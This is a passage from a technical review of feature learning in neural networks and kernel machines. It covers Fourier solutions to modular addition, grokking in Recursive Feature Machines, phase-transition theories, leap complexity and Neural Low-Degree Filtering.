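| $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but for larger $p$ the margin can be tiny. With $p=61$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.995. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, because every frequency gives the right answer its top score, while the wrong answers that score nearly as high vary from one frequency to another.

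To see how neurons produce these waves, write $\omega=2\pi k/p$ and take a neuron that squares its weighted sum. Its weight on the number $j$ is $\cos(\omega j+\varphi)$ for both inputs, where the phase $\varphi$ shifts the wave sideways. Squaring $\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi)$ gives a product of the two waves, which contains the term $\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\varphi)$. The neuron's output weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)$. Averaged over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the score is

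$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c).$$

The last two terms are by-products of squaring. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function" because these terms favour the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$, though only half as strongly as the first term favours the right one. In their network, with 512 ReLU neurons and $p=23$, every neuron had converged to a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The output phases were twice the input phases, as in the calculation.

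Networks can represent this solution, but that doesn't explain why training finds it. Morwani and co-authors offered one reason in 2023. They studied the weights that separate the right answer from the others by the widest margin when a particular norm of the weights is held fixed. Their approach explains why Fourier waves are a good solution for training to end with, but not how training reaches them.

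### How a neuron picks its frequency

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the training data. Raising $a$ by 1 moves every answer one step round the circle, so the statistics that drive early training are shifts. Because a shift changes only a wave's phase, each frequency evolves almost independently of the others.

Within one neuron, a frequency has three strengths: one in the weights on $a$, one in the weights on $b$ and one in the output weights. While the weights are small, each strength grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it. If all three have the same size $r$ and their phases match, this becomes

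$$\frac{dr}{dt}=C\,r^2-\lambda r,$$

where $C$ depends on the data and the activation function. A frequency that starts above $\lambda/C$ grows, and one that starts below it dies out. Growth in proportion to $r^2$ also looks sudden. With $C=1$, no weight decay and a start at 0.01, $r$ is only 0.02 after 50 units of time and 0.1 after 90, but it reaches 1 after 99. A frequency that starts twice as strong takes off in half the time, so a small lead in the random starting weights is enough to win the neuron. He and colleagues prove a similar result and call it a lottery ticket mechanism.

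The equation holds only for small weights, but weight decay also acted as a filter in full training runs. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of all pairs after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and scored 0% on new pairs. With $\lambda=0.0001$, it still fitted the random labels but also got almost all new pairs right. With $\lambda=0.0005$, it generalised and forgot the random labels, and with $\lambda=0.001$ it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero during training, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

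### Grokking in a kernel machine

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether grokking depends on neurons or weight decay by using Recursive Feature Machines, which have neither. These machines alternate between fitting a kernel machine and reweighting the inputs by its average gradient outer product (AGOP). For addition modulo $p=61$, the researchers trained on half of the 3,721 input pairs. Each round fits the training labels exactly, so the training loss is zero from the start. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds, and the test loss hardly moved. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Subtraction, multiplication and division gave similar results.

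Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't rely on weight sizes or on the optimiser. They are right if one explanation must cover both kinds of model. But weight decay can still matter in networks, where it raised accuracy on new pairs from 0% to nearly 100%.

Only the feature matrix and the fit based on it change between rounds. The feature matrix has 122 rows and columns and consists of four blocks. The two on the diagonal have one value on their own diagonal and another everywhere else. The other two, which link $a$ to $b$, develop stripes. They become *circulant*, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one step to the right:

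$$C=\begin{pmatrix}c_0&c_1&c_2\\c_2&c_0&c_1\\c_1&c_2&c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stripes reflect a symmetry of the task. For subtraction, raising both $a$ and $b$ by 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so a matrix with this symmetry has equal entries along each diagonal. For addition, $b$ must fall when $a$ rises to keep the answer the same, so the stripes run the other way. Mallinar and colleagues use the word "circulant" for both patterns.

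For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after reordering the rows and columns. The powers of 2 modulo 5 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, $3\times4=2^3\times2^2=2^5$, which is 2 modulo 5. Ordering the rows and columns by exponent therefore reveals the stripes.

### From stripes to waves

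Circulant matrices are closely connected to the Fourier solution. Take a wave with entries $v_j=e^{2\pi ikj/p}$, a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine together. Entry $m$ in row $j$ of a circulant matrix is $c_{m-j}$, with the index counted modulo $p$, so

$$(Cv)_j=\sum_m c_{m-j}\,e^{2\pi ikm/p}=e^{2\pi ikj/p}\sum_n c_n\,e^{2\pi ikn/p}.$$

The last sum doesn't depend on $j$, so $C$ only multiplies the wave by a number. The same waves are therefore eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. A kernel machine with circulant features compares the two inputs frequency by frequency, although no one programmed waves into it.

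Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes exactly the full sum over frequencies. They choose a matrix by hand for each answer and assume that the machine trains on all $p^2$ pairs. The proof therefore shows that circulant features can carry out the Fourier solution, but it doesn't explain why half the pairs are enough or why an RFM finds such features.

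An experiment with random circulant matrices comes closer to answering the first question. The researchers filled one column of $C$ with random numbers, shifted it to produce the others, and used the resulting matrix to transform the inputs. On the transformed inputs, an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, which learns no features, did better than the RFM that had to learn its own. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the transformed data, but not within 3,000 passes through the original data. Since random circulant matrices work, the exact entries matter little, and what the model lacks at the start is the symmetry.

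Networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons also develop circulant blocks in $W^\top W$. The Pearson correlation between $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across the four operations, so the ansatz held fairly well. However, both the networks and the RFMs spread their weight over many more directions than a multi-index description would lead one to expect. Four directions are enough in principle, a cosine and a sine for each of the two numbers.

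### Progress that test scores miss

The feature matrix improves while the test scores are flat. Mallinar and colleagues track this improvement with two measures. *Circulant deviation* is the variation along the wrapped diagonals of a block, divided by the sum of the block's squared entries, so it is zero for a perfect circulant matrix. *AGOP alignment* is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the one at the end of training. In the RFMs, both measures improved almost steadily during the first rounds. In the networks, for a period of 5 to 10 passes through the data, both measures improved but the test loss did not.

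The test loss also stayed flat before falling, even when the researchers counted only the output for the correct answer. This suggests that the jump doesn't come from measuring accuracy, which ignores any improvement that doesn't change the top-ranked answer. But when the amount of data varies, the RFM's final accuracy rises fairly sharply at about a quarter of the pairs while its test loss improves gradually, so that jump may be largely an effect of measuring accuracy.

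The gradual improvement also counts against the idea that grokking is always a switch from lazy training to feature learning, because an RFM changes its features from the first round. The evidence from the networks is less clear, because circulant deviation improved only after a delay for addition and subtraction. Neither measure could have been used to predict the jump, because one requires knowing the form of the solution and the other requires the finished model.

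### Tasks without partial credit

In modular addition, knowing $a$ alone doesn't help predict the answer, because every answer occurs for exactly one value of $b$. *Sparse parity* is a simpler task with the same property. Each of $d$ inputs is positive or negative at random, and the label depends on the sign of the product of $k$ of them. Knowing $k-1$ of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label either, so a model can't find the relevant inputs one at a time by checking which ones predict it.

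The AGOP of the target function identifies the relevant features, as it did for $x_1x_2$, but the first fit must already capture the product at least slightly.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested RFMs on this task with $d=50$:

| Relevant inputs $k$ | Possible sets of inputs | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 |

The AGOP version and the version based on FACT, the formula for converged networks, both put their weight on the relevant inputs within five rounds. With the data for $k=4$ halved to 25,000 examples, the FACT version went through a sudden transition like those in neural networks.

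The jump was smaller in the star experiment, because test accuracy was already about 80% before the first layer had learned the star. Aeroplanes and trucks differ in many ways, so the network could often be right without the star. In modular addition, a network can't do better than chance until it has found something like the general rule. This suggests that the size of the jump depends partly on how accurate a model can be without the feature.

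### Training data that are too symmetrical

More training data can make an RFM worse. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin trained RFMs on addition modulo 61 using every pair except the 61 doubles, such as $7+7$. The training set contained over 98% of all pairs, but accuracy on the doubles was 0%. When they moved one randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set, accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose to 98%.

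The reason appears to be a symmetry of the training set. Without the doubles, every training pair $(a,b)$ has a mirror image $(b,a)$ with the same answer. The RFM learned only this swap, and its feature matrix had stripes for the swap and little else. The swap doesn't help with doubles, because each double is its own mirror image. Moving a single pair without its mirror image breaks the symmetry. When the researchers moved pairs together with their mirror images, the symmetry remained and accuracy stayed near zero, however many pairs they moved.

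They also tested the explanation in reverse. They started an RFM with a feature matrix that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. If the RFM could use only the swap, it should get a new pair right exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set. This prediction held for every pair. This is stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy because the explanation also predicted which answers would be wrong.

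Other set-ups needed a larger disturbance:

| Task and kernel | Pairs moved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| Addition, Gaussian | 1 | 98% |
| Addition, quadratic | 100 | 62% |
| Addition, quadratic | 200 | 91% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 10 | 13% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 20 | 98% |

Tomàs and colleagues haven't proved why these partitions trap the algorithm. Breaking the data's symmetry isn't always necessary, since an RFM that started with features for a different symmetry got all the withheld pairs right. An RFM normally starts from the identity matrix, which favours no input over another, so any asymmetry has to come from the data. A network starts from random weights, so it may escape such traps more easily, but the experiments cover only RFMs.

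### Wrong labels and missing pairs

RFMs also fall behind networks when some training labels are wrong. In the thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak replaced between 2% and 32% of the training labels with incorrect ones. The networks kept their test accuracy above 80%, but the RFMs' accuracy fell sharply, and with 32% of the labels wrong it was 68 percentage points below the networks'.

To find the cause, Pasternak fitted a Laplace kernel machine to the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% noise. This combination was close to perfect at every noise level and beat the network itself. So a kernel machine can perform well despite wrong labels if it has good features, and the problem is in the AGOP update. This is probably because an RFM fits every training label almost exactly before it computes any slopes, so the slopes reflect the wrong labels too. In the networks of Wang and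 colleagues, by contrast, the single-frequency neurons grew almost entirely because of correctly labelled pairs.

Early training loss is a poor guide to whether this is happening. Wang and colleagues found that the loss at first falls faster with randomly labelled examples than with correctly labelled ones. For a given $a$, random labels repeat some answers, which correct labels never do, and the network can use these repeats to reduce its loss without learning any rule.

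Uneven data caused a similar gap. When Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, the RFMs did much worse. Their accuracy depended almost linearly on the number of *distinct* pairs, and repeated pairs made almost no difference.

The proposed repair changes the labels before each fit. An RFM solves $(K+\lambda I)\,c=y$ for its coefficients, where $K$ holds the similarities between training points. K-Inverse-RFM solves

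$$(K+\lambda I)\,c=K^{-1}y .$$

Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ amplifies the patterns in the labels that the current kernel represents weakly. Pasternak argues that this helps because it encourages the classes to share features. The method also averages the AGOP over several rounds, giving more weight to rounds with a lower training loss. Under label noise, the method closed an average of 64% of the gap to networks, and performed about as well as they did up to about 14% noise. When pairs were drawn evenly but with replacement, it raised test accuracy by 53 percentage points.

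It is unclear how much of this comes from $K^{-1}$, because the repaired version also used a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.01, a thousand times larger than the ordinary RFM's. A larger penalty by itself makes a kernel machine less likely to fit wrong labels. Pasternak also had to replace the power $-1$ with a positive one when the numbers were encoded more compactly.

### A preference that jumps

Physicists explain the sudden appearance of features differently. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) compare grokking to vapour condensing into water. They study networks trained with weight decay and random noise at every step, for long enough that the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. In a suitable limit of wide networks, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, with probability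 proportional to $e^{-S}$, where $S$ acts like an energy. Large weights raise $S$, and weights that help reduce the network's remaining error lower it.

For modular addition, let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights. After rescaling, $S$ is proportional to $p$ times

$$s(\Phi)=\Phi-g\,\Phi^2+\Phi^3 .$$

The first term comes from weight decay, and the last comes from an extra penalty that the researchers added to simplify the analysis. The middle term is the reward for reducing the error. It contains $\Phi^2$ because a neuron needs the frequency in its weights on both $a$ and $b$, so the reward is close to zero when the frequency is weak in those weights.

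At $\Phi=0$ the energy is zero, and for small $\Phi$ the first term dominates, so ignoring the frequency is always a local minimum. At $g=1.8$, $s(1)=0.2$, so ignoring the frequency is better than responding to it. At $g=2$, $s(1)=0$, and the two states are equally good. At $g=2.2$, $s(1)=-0.2$, so responding is better. The best value of $\Phi$ therefore jumps from 0 to about 1 as $g$ passes 2. Because $S$ contains the factor $p$, even a small difference in $s$ makes one state far more likely when $p$ is large.

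The strength of the reward, $g$, grows as the noise falls and is proportional to the square of the remaining error, which depends on what the neurons have learned. The error used to compute the neurons' distribution must therefore match the error that distribution produces. As some neurons adopt the frequency, the error falls and the reward for the others weakens. Over a range of noise levels, only some of the neurons switch, like droplets forming in vapour. For $p=401$ and 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculate that this mixed state begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range the error shrinks by about 30%.

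The theory was tested on trained networks with a different target, a linear function of one direction plus a cubic correction. Here the relevant quantity is a neuron's overlap with that direction. The networks began to learn the cubic part near a noise variance of 0.18, and this transition became sharper as the networks were scaled up. The smallest networks had 150 inputs and 3,000 training examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

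### One equation for sparse parity

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, build on this work and give an explicit equation for sparse parity. Let $m$ be the share of the target that the network has learned, from 0 to 1. For a network with $N$ hidden neurons and an output scaled by $1/\sqrt N$,

$$m=\frac{1-m}{\kappa^2}\left\langle\frac{J(w)^2}{\sigma_a^{-2}+\Sigma(w)/(\kappa^2N)}\right\rangle .$$

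Here $J(w)$ is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the target, $\Sigma(w)$ is the neuron's mean squared activation, $\kappa$ is the noise level and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the output weights before training. The angle brackets average over neurons, whose distribution depends on $m$. Random neurons hardly correlate with a product of four inputs, so $m$ stays near zero when there is too little data or too much noise. Past a critical point, the near-zero solution becomes unstable and $m$ jumps away from zero.

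The researchers compared this with networks of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on a product of 4 out of 35 inputs. The theory predicted roughly when learning would start, but the networks then improved much faster than it predicted. Only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, and these put far more weight on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. The theory misses this because it treats every neuron as a draw from the same distribution and replaces the interactions between neurons with an average.

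Göring and colleagues repair the theory by giving each input its own weight penalty, which falls as the neurons put more weight on that input, so a small preference for an input reinforces itself. With this change, the theory closely matched the networks' error across different amounts of data and noise. The change also makes the noise variance at which learning can start depend only on the number of relevant inputs. In the plain theory, that variance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so adding irrelevant inputs lowers it.

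This feedback resembles that in an RFM, which also makes the inputs that already matter easier to use. But the repaired theory measures each input's importance by its mean squared weight, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ up to scale, while an RFM uses slopes. The two measures are interchangeable only to the extent that the ansatz holds.

### What each account predicts

The physical theory uses the noise, the width and the amount of data to predict the threshold at which a transition happens. Near that threshold, it predicts that individual neurons will fall into separate groups, some that don't respond to the feature and others that specialise in it. The theory describes networks that have trained long enough to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't predict the step at which an ordinary training run will grok. Its calculation for modular addition uses all $p^2$ pairs, so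 none are left for testing generalisation. The theory is also limited by its assumption about how the output scales with width, though *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin et al.) later extended this type of theory to standard scaling by adding correction terms.

The AGOP account predicts which features appear and that they improve before the test scores do. But it gives no threshold, and its progress measures work only in hindsight. It also cannot explain on its own why networks tolerate wrong labels that make an RFM fail.

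The accounts in which features change gradually and those in which they change in a jump could both be right about networks. The AGOP and $W^\top W$ combine the contributions of all the neurons, so they can change smoothly while individual neurons switch abruptly at different times. Tracking individual neurons through a normal training run would show whether this happens. This explanation can't account for the gradual change in an RFM, which has no neurons.

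Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition of the kind that Rubin and colleagues describe. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, and notes that a long delay followed by a sharp change doesn't by itself identify the type of transition. It proposes repeating the experiment at several controlled sizes, because a true transition should sharpen as the system grows, while a merely rapid change need not.

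## How much data feature finding needs and what depth adds

A relevant direction may show up in a simple statistic of the data, such as the correlation between one input and the label, or only in a complicated one, such as the average of the label times a product of four inputs, as in the parity tasks above. The degree of the simplest statistic that reveals a direction largely determines how many examples a model needs to find it. Extra layers can help because a pattern that is a complicated function of the inputs may be a simple function of the features an earlier layer has found.

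### When a direction first correlates with the label

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analysed how SGD finds a single unknown direction $u$. In one of its examples, the target is $y=g(u\cdot x)$ and the model is one neuron with the same function $g$, so $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$. Both $u$ and $w$ have length 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and SGD uses each example only once. The overlap $m=w\cdot u$ measures progress and equals 1 when the neuron has found the direction. A random start gives an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, or about 0.1 when $d=100$.

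The expected loss depends on $w$ only through $m$. The *information exponent* $k$ is the power of $m$ in the first term after the constant when we expand the loss around $m=0$. Two similar targets can have very different exponents. Writing $t$ for $u\cdot x$:

| Target | Expected squared error | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|
| $t^3$ | $30-18m-12m^3$ | 1 |
| $t^3-3t$ | $12-12m^3$ | 3 |

At $m=0.1$, the loss has a slope of $-18.36$ for the first target and $-0.36$ for the second, so the pull on the neuron towards $u$ is about fifty times as strong for the first. The first label correlates with $t$, because the average of $t^3\cdot t$ is 3. Subtracting $3t$ removes this correlation. The second label is uncorrelated with both $t$ and $t^2$, so the direction $u$ is first detectable at degree three.

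Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the number of examples SGD needs grows like $d$ for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for $k\ge3$, up to further logarithmic factors. With $d=100$ inputs, this is on the order of 100 examples for $t^3$, which has $k=1$, and 10,000 for $t^3-3t$, which has $k=3$.

A rough calculation shows where $d^{k-1}$ comes from. With step size $s$, each example moves $m$ by about $s\,m^{k-1}$ on average, but it also adds random noise of size $s$. Over $n$ examples the noise builds up to about $s\sqrt n$. This must stay below the initial overlap of $1/\sqrt d$, so $s$ can be at most about $1/\sqrt{nd}$. To double the overlap, the $n$ average movements must add up to another $1/\sqrt d$:

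$$n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}}\cdot d^{-(k-1)/2}\approx d^{-1/2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\approx d^{k-1}.$$

For $k\ge2$, this initial search uses nearly all the data. Once the overlap is noticeable, the neuron needs at most on the order of $d$ more examples to finish, so its progress is a long plateau followed by a quick improvement.

### Several directions and the staircase effect

When several directions are relevant, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the *leap complexity*. If each input is $+1$ or $-1$, the target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. For a given order of these products, the leap is the largest number of inputs in any one product that haven't appeared in an earlier one. The leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders.

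For example, the "staircase" function $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 1 because each term adds one new input. The product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ by itself has leap 4 because it adds all four inputs at once.

In the shorter staircase $y=x_1+x_1x_2$, learning the first term helps the network learn the second. Early in training, the average update to a ReLU neuron's weight on $x_2$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_2$, counting inputs that don't activate the neuron as zero. Since $x_2^2=1$, $y\,x_2=x_1x_2+x_1$. The $x_1x_2$ part averages to zero for a neuron without a bias, which leaves the average of $x_1$, again counting inputs that don't activate the neuron as zero. If the neuron has 100 weights of equal size, all positive, this average is about 0.04, because $x_1$ has little influence on whether the neuron is active. Once the weight on $x_1$ dominates, the average is 0.5, which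 makes the update to the weight on $x_2$ about twelve times as large.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap $L$ takes SGD about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, with a new example at each step. A kernel machine with a fixed kernel gains nothing from the staircase, since its need for data depends on the degree of the target. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the scales for 100 inputs are:

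| Target | Degree | Leap | Examples for SGD | Examples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 million |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 million |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 4 | 1 million | 100 million |

Adding the term $x_1x_2$ to the four-way product cuts the estimate for SGD by a factor of 10,000.

In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs learned a sum of four products. The products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each contained all the inputs of the one before, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the products one at a time, and the error plateaued before each drop.

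The conjecture is only partly proved. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs, for a representative class of targets, and it assumes that the two layers train separately. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions, because some choices of coefficients make a target harder to learn than its leap suggests. Reusing examples would probably reduce the data needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about $d^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$ examples would then be enough, or 10,000 instead of a million for the four-way product.

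### Finding the directions before predicting well

A fixed kernel learns a target degree by degree. There are roughly $d^p/p!$ products of $p$ different inputs, and the kernel treats them all alike, so it needs about $d^p$ examples to estimate their coefficients. Predicting a target of degree $p^*$ accurately therefore takes about $d^{p^*}$ examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that the AGOP of the fitted kernel machine can reveal the central subspace from far fewer examples. If the part of the target up to some lower degree $p$ already involves all $r$ relevant directions, then with about $d^{p+\delta}$ examples, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the AGOP's top $r$ eigenvectors converge to the central subspace as $d$ grows.

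One of their test targets shows the difference in scale. Let $a$ and $b$ be two perpendicular combinations of 100 inputs, and let

$$y=ab+\tfrac12(a^2-1)(b^2-1).$$

The target has degree $p^*=4$, so accurate prediction takes on the order of $100^4$, or 100 million, examples. The first term has degree $p=2$ and involves both directions, so with $\delta=\frac12$ the AGOP needs on the order of $100^{2.5}$, or 100,000, examples. With that many, the kernel machine has learned $ab$ but not the second term, which accounts for half of the target's variance. As in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, $ab$ has a mean squared slope of 1 in both directions, so both stand out in the AGOP. If the first term were $a^2-1$, the degree-2 part would not involve $b$, and the theorem would require about $d^4$ examples to find both directions.

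The theorem describes the limit of many inputs and leaves the constants unspecified, so these figures give only the scale. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$.
- The kernel is a smooth function of the inner product of two data points, and it can represent every degree up to $p$.
- The target is a polynomial whose degree and number of relevant directions stay fixed as $d$ grows.
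- In every relevant direction, the part of the target up to degree $p$ has a mean squared slope that doesn't shrink towards zero as $d$ grows.
- No single input contributes too much to the relevant directions.

The smoothness condition excludes the Laplace kernel, which RFMs often use. The last condition excludes targets such as $x_1x_2$, whose relevant directions are single inputs. Even without that condition, the theorem would imply no reduction in the data needed for the four-term staircase, because $x_4$ appears only in the degree-4 term. A network can find the inputs of a staircase one after another, but the theorem concerns a single fit.

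Zhu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that recovery works under broader conditions than they can prove. With 100 inputs, the AGOP of the first kernel fit came close to the right subspace while the test error was still fairly large. They also tried the Laplace kernel, Gaussian inputs, and relevant directions made of about four inputs each, which breaks the last assumption.

They also show that one step of their RFM update stretches each relevant direction by a factor of at least $\sqrt{1+\kappa/\eta}$ relative to the irrelevant directions. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest mean squared slope in the relevant directions, and $\eta$ is a small constant that the update adds to every diagonal entry of the AGOP so that no direction's weight can drop to zero. For the example above, $\kappa=1$ and the recommended $\eta$ is about 0.3, which gives a factor of about 2.

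Zhu and colleagues propose a formula for how much this helps the second fit, but it is still a conjecture. Under that formula, the degree that the kernel machine can learn would rise from 2 to about 2.3 in this example, which isn't enough to reach the term of degree 4, so the further improvement they measured over five rounds still needs an explanation.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

The AGOP method first fits a predictor, then looks for the directions the predictor uses. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proposes Neural LoFi, which uses the labels directly to look for directions. Neural LoFi is a simplified model of how a deep network trains from very small weights.

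Let $h_i$ be a layer's input at data point $i$, $w$ the weights of one neuron and $\sigma$ the activation function. Gradient descent moves $w$ in proportion to the average of $r_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot h_i)\,h_i$, times a factor $c$ for the neuron's effect on the output. If all the weights are tiny, the error $r_i$ is close to the label $y_i$, and $c$ is nearly the same at every data point. We can also approximate $\sigma'(w\cdot h_i)$ by $\sigma'(0)+\sigma''(0)\,w\cdot h_i$. The update is then proportional to

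$$c\,\big(\sigma'(0)\,q+\sigma''(0)\,C\,w\big),\qquad q=\frac1n\sum_i y_i h_i,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,h_ih_i^\top .$$

The first term pushes each neuron along $q$, the direction that correlates linearly with the label. The second multiplies $w$ by $C$, a label-weighted version of the covariance matrix. Repeatedly multiplying by $C$ amplifies the components of $w$ along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Because $c$ is positive for some neurons and negative for others, large negative eigenvalues matter as much as large positive ones.

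Neural LoFi replaces this process with explicit steps:

1. Compute $q$ and $C$ from the current features.
2. Keep the direction $q$ and the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project the data onto them.
3. Expand the result into many new features with a fixed random layer and a nonlinear function.
4. Repeat for the next layer, then fit a linear predictor to the final features.

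The approximation assumes that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before and that the layers train one at a time. The proof covers only a short period, during which the term with $C$ changes the weights by much less than their initial size, so the idea that the top eigenvectors eventually dominate is an extrapolation.

### Two small targets

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is $y=x_1x_2$ and we have plenty of data. The entry of $C$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average of $x_1x_2x_jx_k$, which is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are 1 and 2 in either order, and zero otherwise. Within the first two inputs,

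$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $+1$ along $(1,1)$ and $-1$ along $(1,-1)$. Neural LoFi keeps both directions. In terms of the projections $g_1=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $g_2=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, the target is $\frac12(g_1^2-g_2^2)$, which the next layer can easily build from squares. If the method kept only positive eigenvalues, it would miss half of this.

For $y=x_1x_2x_3$, every entry of $C$ is zero, because each entry averages a product of five factors in which at least one input appears an odd number of times. The vector $q$ is also zero, so with a finite sample the first layer would select directions that are only noise. A kernel machine's AGOP can't be used to identify the three inputs either until the fit captures some of the product, which takes about $d^3$ examples. A version of Neural LoFi with higher-degree statistics could detect the product, but it would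 have to solve much harder problems than finding the eigenvectors of a matrix.

The second layer lets the method find terms that the first layer can't detect, such as the product of four inputs in $y=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The first layer can still find all four inputs from the other two terms. Once the second layer has $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ as features, the last term is the product of those two features. The researchers call this *low-degree compositionality*, meaning that depth helps if each layer makes the next useful feature visible in a simple statistic.

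### Comparison with trained networks

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* tests its method, Neural LoFi, on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers compared it with fully connected and convolutional networks trained by gradient descent on 100 to 50,000 images. With few images, Neural LoFi matched and sometimes beat the networks. With more images, it matched them only early in their training, and longer training put the networks ahead. The networks' learning rates were set by a fixed rule and not tuned for each case, so small advantages for Neural LoFi may not mean much. The researchers present Neural LoFi as a model of early feature learning, not a replacement for ordinary training.

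In a more direct test, the researchers compared the features themselves. In a network with four hidden layers, they took the eight directions each layer's weights amplified most and measured how much of them lay within the features Neural LoFi selected. When they trained one layer at a time, the overlap in each layer grew while that layer was training. When they trained all the layers together, the overlap no longer grew in distinct steps, one layer after another. The theory therefore describes layerwise training better than the joint training that practitioners normally use.

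Neural LoFi also estimates when a feature becomes detectable. The feature's eigenvalue in $C$ must exceed the random variation in $C$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so a feature with half the eigenvalue needs about four times as many examples. On CIFAR-10, the estimated eigenvectors settled on their final directions near the predicted sample sizes and in about the predicted order. However, the researchers computed both the predictions and the final directions from the full set of 60,000 images, so the predictions weren't forecasts from a small sample.

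Keeping too many features also made the predictions worse. The best number to keep was intermediate, and it rose or stayed the same as the training set grew. This fits the idea that weak features can't be distinguished from noise until there is enough data.

### Can the AGOP miss the relevant directions?

The same paper contains a result that seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is purely quadratic with a fixed number of relevant directions, and the kernel can represent only quadratic functions. If the number of examples grows more slowly than $d^2$ by at least some small power of $d$, the relevant directions' share of the AGOP's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) tends to zero as $d$ grows. Neural LoFi finds the same directions with somewhat more than $d\log d$ examples. When $d = 100$, $d\log d$ is about 460 and $d^2$ is 10,000.

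The two theorems are compatible because they cover different amounts of data. A purely quadratic target has no linear part, so its relevant directions first appear at degree $p=2$. For such a target, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires more than $d^2$ examples, while the other theorem applies only below $d^2$. If the target also had a linear part that revealed every relevant direction, as it can when there is only one, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues would need only about $d^{1+\delta}$ examples. The other theorem would no longer apply, because the target wouldn't be purely quadratic.

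They also measure success differently. Zhu and colleagues look at the AGOP's top eigenvectors, whereas the negative result concerns the share of the trace. A small share doesn't mean that the top eigenvectors are wrong. The fitted kernel machine has the form $f(x)=\langle Q,\,(xx^\top-I)/\sqrt2\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add them up. When data are scarce, $Q$ is approximately a multiple of

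$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\frac{x_ix_i^\top-I}{\sqrt2}.$$

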